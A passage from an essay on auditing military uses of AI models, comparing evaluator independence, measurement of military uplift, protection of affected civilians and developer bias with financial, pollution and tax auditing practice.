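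Evaluators could also do much of the work without classified data. They could test how well a model plans supply routes or identifies vehicles in commercial satellite photographs, and publish the results. A team with security clearances would then test only what depends on classified data. Charnock and colleagues want developers to be able to remove sensitive material from a public report, with the evaluator stating whether the missing parts matter to its conclusions. Readers would at least know that the public report was incomplete.

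None of this helps if the Pentagon refuses access altogether. Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. An evaluator could do the same and publish the reason, which would embarrass a developer that had promised an independent assessment.

### No agreed measure of military uplift

Auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, but no comparable rules define how much military uplift a model provides, or how much is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that governments have never agreed on acceptable levels of risk from AI, and that the industry has set its own instead.

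Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life. He thought engineers in a democracy should estimate the risk and let the public and its representatives decide how much to accept. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, AI developers now both estimate the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable.

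Starr's division of labor also suggests the reply that an evaluator can measure uplift before anyone agrees on a limit. Suppose 20 intelligence analysts use our developer's model to look for missile launchers in 500 satellite images, while 20 others use their normal software. If the first group takes two hours, the second takes eight, and both make the same number of mistakes, the model has cut the time by three-quarters. Whether that is too much is a political question, but politicians can use the measurement when they debate it.

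Such a test would still miss a great deal. The Brennan Center notes that military leaders credit Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to interpret drone and satellite images, with greatly reducing the time it takes to find and strike targets. The effect on a war depends on what they do with the extra time. They might check each target more carefully or strike four times as many.

"Risk" also has two meanings here. Khlaaf and Myers West worry mainly about models that fail, for instance by misidentifying a target or letting an enemy tamper with them. Military uplift is the danger from a model that works well. The AI Now Institute, where both work, says that developers' usual tests are a weak substitute for established defense testing, which measures whether a system is fit for its purpose. Defense testing is probably the better standard for failures. But a system that passed it would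 be more useful as a weapon, so passing doesn't show whether the uplift is acceptable. An evaluator would have to report on the two dangers separately.

### Nobody on the board for the people at risk

An audit committee acts for shareholders, but a developer's board committee has no duty to people abroad whom a model might help to harm unless the company creates that duty. Directors who defended those people too firmly might lose their seats.

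Pollution auditing is a closer comparison than financial auditing on this point. The people who breathed the smoke in Gujarat didn't own the factories or choose the auditors. The state regulator acted on their behalf, and better audits led factories to pollute less. So outside checks can protect people who have no part in the transaction, as long as a public body uses the results.

But the people near those factories lived in the state whose regulator checked the factories. People in a country at war with the United States can't expect an American agency to put their interests first. International humanitarian law, which limits harm to civilians in war, comes closest to representing their interests. Khlaaf and Myers West want evaluators to test military AI against it. An evaluator could report how often a model mistakes civilians of any nationality for fighters, and a developer could promise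 its board not to sell a model whose error rate exceeded a set limit.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint board members to a body that oversees AI auditors, so that no single government controls it. This might work for civilian models, but the Pentagon seems very unlikely to open its classified systems to inspectors whom foreign governments helped choose, except perhaps those of close allies.

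### A bias that could point either way

Company managers usually want their auditor to accept higher profits, so the auditor knows to look for overstatement. An AI developer that sells to the Pentagon has reason to understate its model's power to the public and overstate it to the Pentagon. An evaluator who looked only for understatement would miss the exaggerated claims.

Managers like to show high profits to investors and low ones to the tax authorities, so large American companies must explain on their tax returns why the two figures differ. The developer could address the same problem by giving its board, the Pentagon and its outside evaluator the same test results. If its sales staff had promised officers a 75 percent saving in time, its assessment team could not easily call the uplift negligible.

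Independence rules also work when the direction of a bias is unknown. In the experiment with the fictional company, the buyer's and seller's auditors leaned in opposite directions, but the remedy for both would be a judge who worked for neither side. For our developer, that means using an evaluator with no stake in the defense contract, whether such a stake would lead to overstating or understating the model's danger.
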